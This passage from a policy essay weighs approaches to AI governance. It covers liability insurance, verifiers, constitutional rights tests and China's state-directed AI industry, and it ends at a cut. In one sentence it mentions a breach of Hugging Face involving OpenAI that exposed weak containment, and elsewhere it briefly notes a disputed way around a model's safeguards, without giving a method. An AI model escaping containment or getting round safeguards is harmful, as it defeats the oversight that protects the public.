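If the rollout goes wrong, hospitals and their patients bear the loss first. They can recover it only by showing that attackers used this model and that the developer was careless. Suppose criminals do $3 billion of damage and the developer has $300 million of insurance, as OpenAI reportedly does. Even if every victim wins in court, the insurer pays a tenth, and victims can recover the rest only if the developer has enough money of its own.

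In *Don't Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees*, Weil (2026) proposes compulsory liability insurance for AI developers. A new ability that the insurer had not evaluated would reopen the policy. In the release case, the insurer could then demand stronger safeguards or a slower rollout within the 30 days, with its own capital at stake. For losses above the insured amount, Weil suggests making every frontier developer pay a share, as American nuclear operators do after an accident at any reactor. This would give developers a reason to care about the safety of their competitors' models.

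Several parties could stop the rollout. The developer could do so under its own written conditions, and it can withdraw access because it keeps the model's files. An insurer could cancel cover. Fathom's *Independent Verification Goes Mainstream* describes a federal draft under which a private verifier that found an imminent threat would notify the US attorney general and participating states, which could then ask a court for an order. Anthropic's proposal would let the government block a model if an outside assessment found unacceptable risk, while OpenAI's would give the government only an advisory role. Fathom campaigns for private verification, but thinks participation should be compulsory where the danger is catastrophic, including the danger of cyberattacks.

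### Irreversible harm, consent and secrecy

Some errors cannot be corrected afterwards. A developer that publishes a model's files cannot recall them, and if a model helped someone start a pandemic, the lesson would come too late. Weil notes that COVID-19 cost the United States an estimated $16 trillion, which no insurer could pay. He proposes making developers pay for near misses. If carelessness created a one-in-a-thousand chance of a $100 billion disaster, a court could add about $100 million in punitive damages to the compensation for any actual victims. He also argues that largely the same precautions, such as secure testing and close monitoring of AI agents, prevent both ordinary losses and catastrophes.

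The case for experimentation therefore depends largely on whether AI dangers appear in small forms before large ones. OpenAI's breach of Hugging Face exposed weak containment before anything worse happened, which favours the experimenters. But if a new model can do far more than its predecessor, its first serious failure may be a large one. The evidence of a concrete threat that Thierer demands might then not exist until the harm has occurred. The case for testing before release is stronger for that kind of model.

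Private governance also protects mainly the people who choose a product. Frazier's dissatisfied users can switch, but a patient whose hospital is attacked was never a customer. Weil gives the example of Underwriters Laboratories, an American product-testing company. Manufacturers pay for its tests, but the system works because the people who buy a toaster are usually the ones it might burn, so they want a safe one. Much of the risk from frontier models falls on outsiders instead. Supporters of experimentation can answer that delay harms outsiders too. Compulsory insurance would at least guarantee outsiders some compensation, but it would not give them a say, which is why Hadfield and Clark want elected governments to set the outcomes.

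Companies may also keep what they learn to themselves. Frazier acknowledges that a firm might hide a safeguard that works very well for the public because it would cost the firm too much. He would rely on regulatory sandboxes, in which companies share data in return for lighter penalties. But companies choose whether to apply, and those with the most to hide have the least reason to. Sabel and Zeitlin make reporting a condition of freedom for everyone in the scheme. This seems better, although it requires a government willing to compel disclosure.

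Hired verifiers may not report honestly either. A developer that can choose its verifier will tend to choose a lenient one, as banks did with credit-rating agencies before the 2008 financial crisis. Hadfield and Clark cite that failure, along with the underfunded official oversight that preceded the Boeing 737 MAX crashes. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) suggests limiting how many of a verifier's staff may come from the industry and requiring staff to sell any shares they hold in it. SB 813 forbids payment that depends on the result, but a verifier could still be lenient to win repeat business. Hadfield and Clark rely on the threat of losing a licence to keep verifiers honest. Weil objects that a government with enough expertise to catch lenient verifiers would have much less need for them.

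## The case for constitutional rights

Official inspectors and hired verifiers are useful only if the public can trust them. The case for constitutional rights assumes that whoever controls a powerful technology will sometimes abuse it, whether a minister, a company or a regulator that has grown too close to either. A right lets the victim stop the abuse without first winning an election or persuading an official.

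Elections are a weak remedy when AI harms only a few people. Suppose a city's face recognition system makes a million residents slightly safer but leads the police to arrest 30 innocent people a year. Most voters have no reason to complain, but a court has to hear any one of the 30 and give reasons for its decision. Those 30 also know things the police do not, such as where they were at the time of the crime. The right to sue lets them use that knowledge, much as Hayek argued that prices let people use local knowledge.

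Risse argues in *A Commentary on Why Global AI Governance is Failing Human Rights* that a real commitment to rights has to constrain both the state and the market. Constitutional traditions agree that rights constrain the state, but they differ on how far rights constrain the market.

### Limits on government and duties to protect

In the American tradition, rights are mainly limits on government. The First Amendment protects speech, the Fourth forbids unreasonable searches, and the due process clauses require a fair procedure before the government takes someone's life, liberty or property. These clauses do not bind an ordinary private company, and they rarely oblige the government to intervene. In *DeShaney v. Winnebago County* (1989), the Supreme Court ruled against a boy whom county social workers had left with a violent father, holding that the due process clause gave him no right to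 protection from private violence.

People in this tradition fear that a state with power over AI will use it against its critics. The digital rights group EFF argues that the Pentagon's measures against Anthropic violated the First Amendment because the administration wanted to punish an uncooperative company. In *AI and the First Amendment*, Barthold (2026) argues that treating AI output as speech, even when it is infuriating, is clearly better than letting the government decide what AI may produce.

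Germany's Federal Constitutional Court has held since 1975 that the state also has a duty to protect people's lives against threats from other people, though legislators have wide discretion over the means. In 2021 the court accepted that this duty covers climate change, but found that parliament had not breached it. The EU Charter of Fundamental Rights contains a similar idea. Article 8 gives everyone a right to the protection of personal data, which EU legislators have turned into rules that bind companies. Since 2018 the EU's Court of Justice has also applied some Charter rights, such as the ban on religious discrimination, directly in disputes between private parties.

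The two traditions can reach opposite conclusions about the same AI law. California's AB 2013 makes AI companies publish high-level summaries of their training data. According to Transformer's *The lawsuit that could kill all AI transparency laws*, Elon Musk's company SpaceXAI is challenging the law on the ground that the First Amendment protects companies from being forced to speak. Under a duty of protection, the state may owe its citizens these summaries, since a patient cannot object to a company's use of her medical records without knowing about it. One tradition would likewise treat a ban on releasing a dangerous model as censorship, and the other as protection of life.

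Neither the tradition of limiting government nor that of protecting people from companies is enough alone. Limits on government don't help a tenant rejected by a private landlord's software. Protection against companies can coexist with unchecked state power. In Risse's account, China's data protection law restricts how companies handle personal data but preserves the state's own access without meaningful independent oversight.

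### How a rights case works

A person must first show standing, the right to bring a case. American federal courts require a concrete injury that the defendant caused and that a court order could remedy, so general alarm about AI does not qualify, though a customer's loss might. When the US government forced Anthropic to withdraw Fable 5 in June 2026, the legal software company Legion LegalTech sued. According to MLex's *Anthropic customer Legion LegalTech sues US* (2026), Legion based its case on its contractual right to use the model, which was integral to its product. In the EU, most people sue in a national court, which can ask the Court of Justice how to interpret the Charter. They can also complain to a data protection authority free of charge.

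The claimant then has to show what the government did wrong. Often the easiest argument is that the official had no legal power to act, because the judge can then avoid the constitutional question. Legion argued that the order exceeded the export control and emergency powers statutes. If the claimant relies on a constitutional right instead, they have to show that the government has restricted it. Under the more demanding tests, the government then has to justify the restriction.

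Since a full trial can take years, the judge may issue an interim order. In the United States, a claimant seeking a preliminary injunction must show that it is likely to win, that it is likely to suffer harm that money cannot repair later, and that the balance of hardships and the public interest favour an order. This is why Legion described its harm as "immediate, irreparable, and existential", as quoted in *Legion LegalTech sues US over Anthropic Fable 5 and Mythos 5 shutdown* (The Next Web, 2026). Such orders can work quickly. On 26 March 2026 a federal judge in California suspended the government's blacklisting of Anthropic. By 6 April the government had told the court that it had withdrawn its guidance and restored access to the company's products, according to *Anthropic Blacklisting Blocked, For Now* (Mayrell, 2026).

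At the end of the case, the court can cancel the decision, forbid its repetition, order an agency to delete data or award compensation. If the court cancels a decision only because of a procedural mistake, the agency can usually make the same decision again with better reasons.

### A ban on police face recognition, tested twice

Suppose a law forbids the police to use live face recognition in public without a judge's warrant. Police looking for a murder suspect get a warrant to scan one railway station for two days, and the cameras scan 60,000 travellers. If the software wrongly flags one person in 1,000, officers receive about 60 false alerts for at most one true match. A traveller they stopped sues, arguing that the law should not allow such warrants at all.

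A German or EU court would apply the proportionality test, which has four steps:

1. Legitimate aim: the state wants to catch a murderer, which easily qualifies.
2. Suitability: the scan only has to help. Even with 60 false alerts it might, so the law passes.
3. Necessity: the court looks for a milder method that would work as well. If the police could have traced the suspect's phone, the scan was unnecessary. The law should therefore make them show the judge that other methods have failed, and delete every face that does not match.
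4. Fair balance: the court weighs the gain against the loss of privacy for 60,000 people and the distress of the 60. A murder probably justifies it, but a stolen bicycle would not.

The law would probably survive if it limited warrants to serious crimes, short periods and particular places, but it would probably fail the fourth step if it allowed a warrant for any offence.

The ban could also face a challenge in a German court. If a child disappeared and the police needed six hours to obtain a warrant, the parents could argue that the state had failed in its duty to protect life. They would win only if the protection were plainly inadequate, but a sensible legislature would guard against this problem by letting the police start an emergency search first and get a judge's approval within hours.

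In the United States, most of the argument takes place before a court applies the test. The parents have no constitutional right to police protection. The traveller would rely on the Fourth Amendment, which requires searches to be reasonable, and a specific warrant usually satisfies that requirement. To reach strict scrutiny, a challenger has to show that the law burdens a fundamental right heavily enough. Protesters gathering at the station could do so if they persuaded the court that the scan seriously burdened their freedom of association.

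Strict scrutiny requires the government to show that a measure is narrowly tailored to serve a compelling interest. Mark and Scher (2025) explain in *Governing AI R&D* that the measure must restrict neither much more nor much less than the interest demands, though the fit need not be perfect. Catching a murderer is a compelling interest, and a warrant to scan for one suspect's face at one station over two days, with other faces deleted immediately, has a fair chance of passing. If the law allowed such warrants for minor theft, it would probably fail both parts of the test. If it allowed them only at anti-government demonstrations, it would almost certainly fail, because police could scan thousands of peaceful marchers but not look for a murderer at a football match.

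The tests produce similar results here, but judges apply them differently. American judges choose a level of scrutiny, and that choice often decides the case. Intermediate scrutiny, a milder level, requires only a substantial connection to an important interest. Proportionality applies to almost any restriction of a right, and judges must openly weigh the harm to the 60 travellers, which makes the test more flexible and less predictable.

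### Power bound by rules

Just Security makes a version of the rights argument when it says that legal limits on power matter more than the amount of regulation. Its essay on Canada's 2026 AI strategy asks whether a state controls AI through public rules, set in advance and open to challenge, or through discretion that people can contest only afterwards. Two governments might each delay a new model for three weeks. One acts under a statute with a published threshold, gives written reasons and faces a judge within days. The other has an official telephone the company. Both companies bear the same regulatory burden, but only the first can find out what it did wrong.

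On this measure the usual ranking of countries changes. Japan's national AI statute carries no penalties, while American officials can apply heavy pressure through procurement and export controls even though the United States has no comprehensive AI statute. Canada also lacks a comprehensive AI law, but its federal agencies must assess the impact of automated decisions about individuals, tell people beforehand, explain the outcome and provide a way to challenge it. Just Security therefore places Canada with the EU among the rule-bound regimes, and the United States at the discretionary end.

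The June order against Fable 5 was highly discretionary. The government did not publish the order or its reasons, according to Just Security. A senior Commerce Department official later told Congress that other agencies had not reviewed the order and were not required to, S&P Global (2026) reported. Anthropic accepted that the government should be able to block unsafe releases, but only through a statutory process that is "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts", as quoted in Reason's *The White House vs. Anthropic's New AI Model* (2026).

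Just Security partly concedes a limit to this argument. Canada's rules bind government agencies, while its private sector relies largely on voluntary compliance. A state can use its own power properly and still fail to regulate dangerous companies, so assessing how it uses that power does not settle how much regulation a risk requires.

### The institutions it needs

- Independent courts: the government cannot dismiss judges for unwelcome rulings, and some judges are available to hear urgent cases within days.
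- Standing for affected people: this has to include people who never bought the product. Organisations should be able to sue on behalf of many people whose individual losses would not pay for a lawyer.
- Reasons for decisions: a judge cannot review an unexplained decision, and written reasons stop officials from inventing better ones once somebody sues.
- Access to evidence about the system: the claimant needs error rates, logs and test results, which companies and police forces prefer to keep secret. Closed hearings and court-appointed experts can protect real secrets.
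- Independent data protection bodies: many people never learn that software has judged them, so somebody must be able to inspect without waiting for a lawsuit. Article 8 of the EU Charter requires such an authority.

### The release case under the rights model

An official who wants to stop the release needs a statute, and without one the developer should win without any need to discuss hacking. The Commerce Department's order against Fable 5 gave Anthropic 90 minutes to comply, according to HSF Kramer, and probably rested on export control law. *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) finds that legal basis plausible but uncertain. The law clearly covers a model's weights, the numbers that let anyone with enough computing power run a copy. It is much less clear that a foreigner who uses the model over the internet receives an export. The hypothetical developer also sells only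 online access, so it could make the same objection. Blocking release to the public would raise a further problem, because export law governs foreigners and the developer also has domestic customers.

Even a doubtful export order is hard to challenge. The Export Control Reform Act exempts decisions made under it from the Administrative Procedure Act, the statute that normally lets American courts set aside arbitrary agency actions. The developer would have to argue that officials had exceeded their authority under the Act or violated the Constitution.

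A statute written for the purpose could avoid most of these difficulties. The First Amendment may apply, since the government would be restricting a text-generating product in advance. Courts require proof of "direct, immediate, and irreparable" damage for an outright ban on publication. Mark and Scher expect courts to accept a licensing scheme more readily if it has clear standards, prompt decisions and judicial review, and puts the burden of proof on the government. Vagle would build such protections into any licensing of weights, even though it is unclear whether weights are speech (*A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*, 2026).

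Under such a statute, the agency might issue a temporary order on day 10 with written reasons and a public summary. The developer could contest the facts, or argue that a complete block is excessive because a release limited to vetted defenders would be enough. A judge could hear the evidence in private by day 15, with an independent expert, and rule on an interim order by day 20. A final judgment would take months, and appeals could take years.

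The interim ruling would matter most. If the judge wrongly upholds the block, the developer loses sales and defenders lose time. If the judge wrongly lifts it, criminals will keep the attack programs they have already obtained, even if the model is later withdrawn. This favours the same short, fixed-term block that suits the state-led model.

What people can do if their government fails to act depends on their country's constitutional tradition. If the government does nothing to prevent an attack, a German hospital patient could claim that it had failed to protect life, though the court would probably let officials choose how to do so. An American patient could not normally force an agency to act and would have to sue the developer, which would be difficult because no attack has happened yet. *Nonprofits Sue Five Frontier AI Companies to Freeze Development* (Nagle, 2026) reports that four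 organisations have taken this route, suing Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceXAI over the risk of cyberattacks and catastrophe.

People who want to challenge a decision also need to know how the government makes it. Allen (2026) reports in *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release* that the campaign group Protect Democracy has sued for information about the framework the White House could use to review advanced models.

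### Objections and replies

Courts are slow, and the government may loosen or lift a restriction before they reach a final ruling. In the 1990s a student, Daniel Bernstein, sued over rules that required a licence to publish his encryption program. He won in the lower court, but SAN's *The US has classified code as weapons before* (2026) recounts that the government loosened the rules during the appeal, and the case ended without a final appellate verdict. In the Fable 5 dispute, Legion sued on 23 June, and on 30 June the government lifted the order after negotiating with Anthropic, which had not gone to court. HSF Kramer suggests that other companies may also do better by cooperating. But *Algorithmic Prior Restraint* objects that the model came back with filters whose thresholds the Commerce Department had reviewed in private, with no published standard. A company that negotiates can accept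 terms that its users never had a chance to contest.

Interim orders and statutory deadlines answer part of this objection. The rest concerns people who do not know about a harm until it has happened. Mei and Broyde (2025), in *Reclaiming Constitutional Authority of Algorithmic Power*, argue that both European procedures and American federalism neglect the question of who authorised an algorithm to exercise public power. They would let representative bodies, including tenant councils and tribal governments, refuse such systems within their own domains. The decision would then come earlier, though a tenant council is poorly placed to judge a frontier model.

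Critics also doubt that judges understand the technology, but judges often don't need to. In the Anthropic case, the judge could compare the government's claim that the company was a risk with the government's own record. Mondaq's *The Orwell Card* describes how the military had given the company a $200 million contract and a top-secret clearance while the same usage restrictions were in force. Judges can still disagree, and in September 2026 an appeals court upheld a parallel risk designation under a different law, according to HSF Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld*.

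The Fable 5 dispute would have been harder for a court to decide. By Rozenshtein's account, the government's side described a way around the model's safeguards that could make a cyberweapon work, while Anthropic described a narrow weakness that revealed a few minor flaws already known to the government. A judge could not settle that disagreement from first principles and would need test results from someone other than the two parties. The rights model therefore depends on the independent testing body that supporters of a capable state also want.

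*The Once and Future Fable 5* (2026) predicts that officials will work around or ignore court rulings on AI that they find unacceptable enough. The government's compliance with the March injunction is evidence against this, but that order concerned contracts. Nobody has yet tested a court's authority over a model that officials sincerely regard as a weapon.

The most serious objection is that companies use constitutional rights to block regulation. SpaceXAI wants courts to apply strict scrutiny to California's disclosure law, and according to Transformer, a broad ruling for the company could endanger almost any disclosure law. *LLMs and SCOTUS* goes further and concludes that because AI output is speech, nearly all regulation of AI is unconstitutional.

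That conclusion ignores the difference between regulating a message and regulating what a product does. Lawfare's *AI Safety Laws Are Not (Necessarily) a First Amendment Problem* (2024) argues that no human writes or reads a model's weights as a message, and that safety rules target dangerous abilities. It compares them to a ban on fires in a dry year, which is lawful even though it stops protesters from burning effigies. *AI Outputs Are Not Protected Speech* (2024) adds that a chatbot's answer is no more the asker's speech than a human's answer would be. Mark and Scher instead expect courts to protect text that people produce with AI as an amplified form of their own speech, and they advise legislators to plan for strong protection.

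Courts already have a way to separate speech from conduct. In 1968 the Supreme Court upheld the conviction of David O'Brien, who had burned his draft card in protest, because the law punished destroying the card, not his opinion. FIRE's *What can burning a draft card teach us about agentic AI?* applies the same reasoning to AI that acts as well as talks, and warns that one system can switch between speaking and acting. A law against chatbots that criticise the government would therefore fail, while a company ordered to test its model for hacking ability would have a weak free-speech defence. The model in the release case also produces text, but officials would be restricting it because that text can be used to break into hospital computers.

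## Whether state direction builds a stronger AI sector: the evidence from China

China offers the largest test of whether public plans and money can build a stronger AI sector than companies would have built alone. The test is not a pure one, because Chinese AI companies compete fiercely and officials also use pilots and sandboxes, which belong to the experimental model. But the central government sets goals for the whole industry, steers public money towards them and can block foreign takeovers of successful companies. China's record is therefore direct evidence about the version of the state-led model in which the state directs the industry.

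### How a plan reaches a company

In August 2025 the State Council, China's cabinet, issued an opinion known as AI Plus, *Deepening the Implementation of the "Artificial Intelligence+" Initiative*. It calls for AI to spread in six areas, including science, industry, consumption and government. According to the English text on the newsletter Geopolitechs, adoption of new smart devices, AI agents and similar applications should exceed 70% by 2027 and 90% by 2030. The 15th Five-Year Plan (2026–2030) put AI at the centre of national planning. In DigiChina's *Forum* (2026), a collection of expert comments on the plan, Martin Chorzempa of the Peterson Institute counts 52 mentions of AI, up from six in the previous plan.

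Neither document specifies who must do what, or with how much money. Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment, a think tank, describes such policies as "call-and-response" (*China's Big AI Diffusion Plan is Here. Will it Work?*). The leaders announce a priority, and officials everywhere know that acting on it will help their careers. After an earlier AI plan in 2017, a Beijing district's police spent 2.75 million yuan on software for tracking people, and a Nanjing development zone put 8 billion yuan into an AI fund. Private investors used to follow, expecting subsidies and profits.

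The response to AI Plus runs through several channels:

- Ministries: they write plans for their own industries. People's Daily's *China steps up efforts to advance AI-assisted manufacturing* describes one from the industry ministry and seven other departments, who want 1,000 advanced industrial agents and 500 typical factory uses by 2027.
- Provinces and cities: they write local versions. Chongqing Municipal Government's *重庆市“十五五”人工智能发展规划（2026—2030年）* (2026), the city's AI plan, repeats the national 90% target and adds a goal of more than 250 billion yuan (about $37 billion) for its core AI industries by 2030.
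- Government guidance funds: a central or local government puts in the first money and chooses the priority industries. Professional managers then invest it, often alongside private investors.
- The national computing network: it pools data centres across the country, so that work can go to machines that would otherwise stand idle.
- Pilot bases: companies test AI for one industry and turn what works into standards. Xinhua's *China Focus* (2026) counts more than 30 national bases, including one for industrial software in Jinan.
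- Purchasing: public bodies and state-owned firms give Chinese suppliers a market. DiPippo, Sine and Lenain (2026), in *China's Techno-Industrial Strategy in the Xi Era*, a report for the research organisation RAND, list a 2025 rule that gives domestic products a 20% price advantage in government tenders. A Chinese server offered at 120,000 yuan would count as 96,000 and beat a foreign one at 100,000. State firms must also consider newly developed Chinese equipment on equal terms with established products, and an insurance scheme covers the financial risk of buying early.

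### What the venture studies found

Guidance funds are the best-studied of these channels. By 2025 governments had committed more than 13 trillion yuan (about $1.9 trillion) to them, and the funds had invested roughly half of that, according to DiPippo and colleagues.

*Government as Venture Capitalists in AI* (Beraja, Peng and colleagues, 2024) compares government venture funds with private ones. Because government funds often invest in other funds, the researchers traced the money through 6,514 intermediate funds until they could link more than 90% of it to particular companies. According to *Government Venture Capital and AI Development in China*, a summary from SCCEI, a Stanford research centre, the study covers 1,863 government funds, more than 9,000 AI companies and, for comparison, 331,302 private investments between 2000 and 2023.

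Private funds clustered on the rich coast, while government funds invested all over the country and were over-represented in poorer provinces. One likely reason is that local government funds often have to invest in their own area.

Government funds also tended to choose AI companies that had produced less software before the investment. These companies then grew faster, increasing their software output by 500% by 2023, but their total output did not overtake that of privately backed companies. For example, a company that went from 2 programs to 12 would have grown by 500%, but it would still have far fewer programs than one that grew by 300%, from 10 to 40.

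Of the 4,115 AI companies with both government and private investors, 71% received government money first. Private investors were especially likely to follow when a fund from the company's home town had invested directly in a company with a weak record. Beraja and colleagues suggest that such funds help make up for a lack of reliable information about companies. If so, part of the success comes from the local knowledge that Hayek thought central planners lacked, and local governments deserve more credit than Beijing. Private investors may also follow because official backing makes permits and contracts easier to get. The study can't show what private investors would have done without the government funds, and SCCEI concludes that it remains unclear whether the results justify the money.

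*The Promise and Pitfalls of Government Guidance Funds in China* (Wei, Ang and Jia, 2023) examined 1,849 funds, using a commercial database and a handful of interviews in Beijing. By 2021, only 26% had raised their target amount and only about a third had made any investments. More than 61% were still raising money, so some may have caught up later. Wei and colleagues blame a shortage of good private partners and start-ups, turnover among local leaders and the difficulty of judging a fund's performance.

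The best-known exception is the national semiconductor fund, or Big Fund, which reported a 125% return between 2014 and 2019. In 2022 corruption investigators began investigating its senior managers, who were accused of steering billions to favoured firms and embezzling state money.

Guidance funds also provide too little patient finance. DiPippo and colleagues find that they typically last six or seven years, whereas many hard-technology companies need 12 to 15. More than half of local funds also made start-ups promise to buy back the investor's shares if they missed targets for revenue or a stock market listing, which makes the investment more like a loan. Leia Wang, a researcher at Carnegie and the Centre for the Governance of AI, explains this impatience in *Why China's AI Bubble Is Also Industrial Policy*. National funds pass money to regional funds, which pass it to private managers.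 Local officials change posts every three to five years and want results before they move, so a 20-year national horizon shrinks to three to five years by the time the money reaches a company.

In January 2026 the central government brought all the funds under common rules, which list encouraged and forbidden investments and set yearly evaluations that can lead to a cut in government money. It is too early to tell whether officials will withdraw money from funds that fail.

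### Tighter budgets and idle data centres

Local governments now have less money to respond to a call from Beijing. They relied heavily on land sales, and the property slump reduced that income. Sheehan cites an estimate that government revenue fell from about 25% of GDP in 2015 to about 19% in 2025. DiPippo and colleagues find that direct subsidies, tax breaks and government procurement all levelled off or fell after peaking around 2022.

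The Chinese government has responded by relying more on mandates. It tells banks to lend more to manufacturers, and tells state firms and agencies to buy Chinese technology. If a state-owned power company has to replace a foreign control system with a Chinese one that costs more and needs two years of adjustments, the company bears the cost and no subsidy appears in any budget. DiPippo and colleagues leave open whether mandates are more efficient than spending or merely create unfunded obligations. Mandates also make the return on Chinese industrial policy harder to calculate, because a growing share of the cost is hidden.

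Data centres show how call-and-response can go wrong. The East Data, West Computing programme was supposed to move heavy computing to western provinces, where power is cheap. Wang reports that developers proposed more than 500 data centre projects in 2023 and 2024, many outside the west. Many centres have since stood idle or run at 20% to 30% capacity, and more than 100 projects have been cancelled.

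Official figures look better. *陸上半年AI開源大模型全球下載量破100億次 智慧算力年增177％* (魏, 2026) reports that the industry ministry put China's AI computing power at 2,185 exaflops in June 2026, up 177% in a year. An exaflop is a billion billion calculations per second. The ministry also reported that 71.4% of the country's data centre racks were in use. Both accounts can be true, since a rack full of equipment counts as occupied even if its chips are idle.

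Kendra Schaefer of the consultancy Trivium China writes in the DigiChina forum that local governments raced to meet digital targets, often without regard for the power grid or for demand. The new Five-Year Plan gives central planners more say over where data centres go. But she also traces some of the waste to state firms and agencies, whose preference for running their own machines has kept cloud use in China at about 28%, against roughly 60% in the United States. An idle data centre is more wasteful than an idle car factory because it ties up advanced chips that China can't easily replace, as well as money.

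### The American comparison

American technology companies have built far more AI infrastructure than China has, mostly with private money. Fortune reported in October 2026 that Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft and Meta planned to spend up to about $740 billion in total on data centres and other capital projects in 2026. According to SCCEI, Chinese government venture funds invested $912 billion across all strategic industries over a decade, including about $210 billion (23%) in AI-related firms. The four American companies could therefore spend more than three times as much in one year as those funds put into AI in ten. The comparison is rough, because some of the American money is not for AI and Chinese companies also invest their own money.

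The gap in compute is wide too. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* (2026) estimates that Huawei's data centre in Inner Mongolia, one of China's largest, cost $6.4 billion and has the computing power of about 81,000 Nvidia H100 chips. In a November 2026 analysis of China's compute gap, Epoch AI put that computing power at about 7% of the capacity of the world's largest AI data centre, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee.

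The best Chinese models are much closer to the American ones. In December 2026 the AI researcher Sebastian Raschka calculated that Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese company Moonshot, was about three months behind the best closed models on public sale. Kimi is an open-weight model, which anyone can download, and the best American open-weight model was about six months behind. Tech Times' *China's State AI Fund Backs DeepSeek in Up-to-$4 Billion Round* (2026) reports that in May CAISI, the US government's testing centre, put DeepSeek's V4-Pro about eight months behind the leading American models. The two estimates cover different models and dates, and CAISI's included two private tests that developers could not prepare for. American companies also have stronger models that they have not released, so the true gap is probably larger than Raschka's figure.

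A lag of months is impressive for a country with so much less compute, but it is unclear how much of the credit belongs to planning. David Lin (2026), a former CIA analyst, argues in *Forged in a Knife Fight* that market forces have driven China's AI rise as much as state direction has. He describes price wars, the poaching of researchers and provinces that finance rival companies. In May 2024 ByteDance cut the price of its Doubao model by 99%, and Alibaba, Baidu and Tencent followed within days. Lin also says that Chinese companies, including Moonshot and DeepSeek, have trained on the output of American models to acquire their abilities. If so, China's progress is partly a by-product of the American build-out.

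### What the chip controls explain

Since 2022 the United States has restricted exports of advanced chips and chipmaking equipment to China. Without these controls, Chinese companies could have bought much of the computing power they lack, so the compute gap can't simply count as a failure of Chinese planning. CFR's *China's AI Chip Deficit* estimates that three million of Nvidia's H200 chips would give China more AI computing power than it could produce at home until 2028 or 2029.

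The controls also limit what Chinese factories can make. AI chips need high-bandwidth memory, and Epoch AI calculates that Nvidia has 73 times as much usable memory of this kind as Huawei in 2026. It expects the gap to narrow to 11 times by 2028 as Chinese production grows, while Nvidia's lead in performance per chip widens. Schaefer concludes that progress in advanced chipmaking is now an engineering problem, and that the state can do little to speed it up. When the broad controls began, the Big Fund was eight years old and had not made China independent of foreign chips. But it had helped finance SMIC and YMTC, the chipmakers on which China now depends, and without them the controls would have hurt more.

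Some of the shortage is China's own choice. Lin reports that the government stops Chinese companies from buying American chips that they could legally buy, in order to create demand for Huawei's. This puts the companies at a disadvantage. Epoch AI's *Why China Isn't About to Leap Ahead of the West on Compute* describes the software for Chinese chips as buggy, unstable and poorly documented, and predicts that developers will prefer Western chips whenever they can get them. The policy may eventually benefit China if Huawei improves with practice. For now, it means that the compute gap is not a direct measure of how much American policy has hurt China.

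The effects of Chinese and American policy are also hard to separate in finance. Wang reports that the share of Chinese venture deals involving foreign investors, by value, fell from 54.8% in 2018 to about 20% in 2023. American investment restrictions and Beijing's crackdown on its technology companies both contributed. The crackdown began in earnest when regulators fined Alibaba a record 18.2 billion yuan in 2021. By 2024 state-owned capital supplied 82% of new money for venture funds. A Chinese start-up that takes state money today may be doing so because of industrial policy, because of American restrictions or because it has no other investors.

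### How many companies use AI

AI Plus is mainly about spreading AI through the economy, so adoption may be a fairer test of it than the race for the best model. Chinese agencies publish several figures, which measure different things:

- Over 80%: this is the planning commission's "penetration rate" of AI in key industries. Xinhua repeated it in December 2026, and Global Times' *China's high AI penetration offers a new perspective on global industrial cooperation* discussed it in July, but neither gave a definition. It might mean only that most key industries contain some AI.
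- Over 30%: this is the industry ministry's figure for manufacturers "above designated size" that use AI, as reported in Global Times' *China's core AI industry exceeds 1.2 trillion yuan* (2026). The threshold is annual revenue of 20 million yuan, about $3 million, so many of these firms are not large by international standards.
- 34.2%: a state research centre gives this as the adoption rate of AI in priority manufacturing uses in the first half of 2026, according to 马 and 汪 (2026), in *上半年制造业人工智能重点场景应用普及率超34%*, a Xinhua report.
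- 10.6%: the same centre found that this share of manufacturers above the threshold use large AI models, the technology behind chatbots.

The 10.6% figure is the most useful one on recent AI, because a looser definition could count a factory for using a camera that checks parts for scratches. The 34.2% figure can be compared over time, and it rose by 5.5 percentage points in a year. None of these figures measures progress towards the AI Plus targets of 70% and 90%, which concern smart devices and agents. Sheehan notes that the targets in such plans are often too vague to measure precisely. Officials whose careers depend on the campaign also have little reason to prefer a strict definition.

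Even an exact figure would not show that the campaign caused the adoption. The price war among Chinese developers cut the cost of using their models by more than 90%, according to Wang, and factories would have bought more AI at those prices even without a government plan. But public money helped fund some of the companies in the price war.

### DeepSeek and Manus

The Chinese government also influences successful private companies that it did not create. DeepSeek began as a hedge fund's side project and at first refused outside capital because, according to Lin, it wanted to protect its global ambitions from Beijing. In May 2026, when DeepSeek was negotiating its first outside investment, the press reported that the National Artificial Intelligence Industry Investment Fund, a state fund, was expected to lead the round.

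The state's eventual share was much smaller. Mint's *DeepSeek becomes China's most valuable AI startup after over $7.4 billion fundraise* reports that DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, contributed around $3 billion and the state fund around $150 million, or 2% of the total. But The Paypers' *DeepSeek raises USD 7 bln in debut funding round* reports that the fund obtained special rights. Other investors had to invest through a partnership that Liang manages, give up voting rights and keep their money in for five years. The state fund bought its shares directly, can vote and may sell earlier.

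In October DeepSeek was completing a second funding round of about 100 billion yuan ($15 billion), with the battery maker CATL and the internet company Tencent among the largest investors. Reuters' *DeepSeek wrapping up $15 billion fundraising to fuel AI race* (2026) also reports that the state backs many of the investors who showed interest. Liang still controls the company. Lin attributes DeepSeek's move towards state-backed investors mainly to its need for compute, which some of them could provide. If that is right, American chip controls have given the Chinese state influence over a company that had tried to keep its distance.

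Chinese regulators used a blunter form of control on Manus, a company that makes AI agents. Manus grew out of a Chinese start-up, moved its headquarters to Singapore and agreed in December 2025 to a takeover by Meta for about $2 billion. Regulators began reviewing the deal in January. In March they restricted two of the founders from leaving China, and in April the planning commission ordered the companies to undo the purchase, which had already closed, according to The Decoder's *China blocks Meta's $2 billion acquisition of AI startup Manus*. Lin says that Beijing had never before used its security review of foreign investment to reverse a completed acquisition. One person close to the decision expected the order to work mostly as a warning, because completed deals are hard to unwind. Yet in August Manus announced that it would become independent again, as ChinaTechNews' *Manus splits from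 Meta after China orders reversal of $2bn deal* (2026) reports.

The order kept a leading company out of American hands, which subsidies alone could not have done. It may also discourage founders from starting the next one in China. IBTimes UK's *How China Stopped Meta's $2B+ Manus AI Deal* relays reports that American investors now need Beijing's approval to put money into Moonshot, StepFun or ByteDance, and quotes the consultant Duncan Clark's lesson for founders: "if you start in China, you stay in China". Founders who want foreign investors therefore have a reason to start elsewhere, and Chinese statistics will not include the companies they start there.

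### What direction can take credit for

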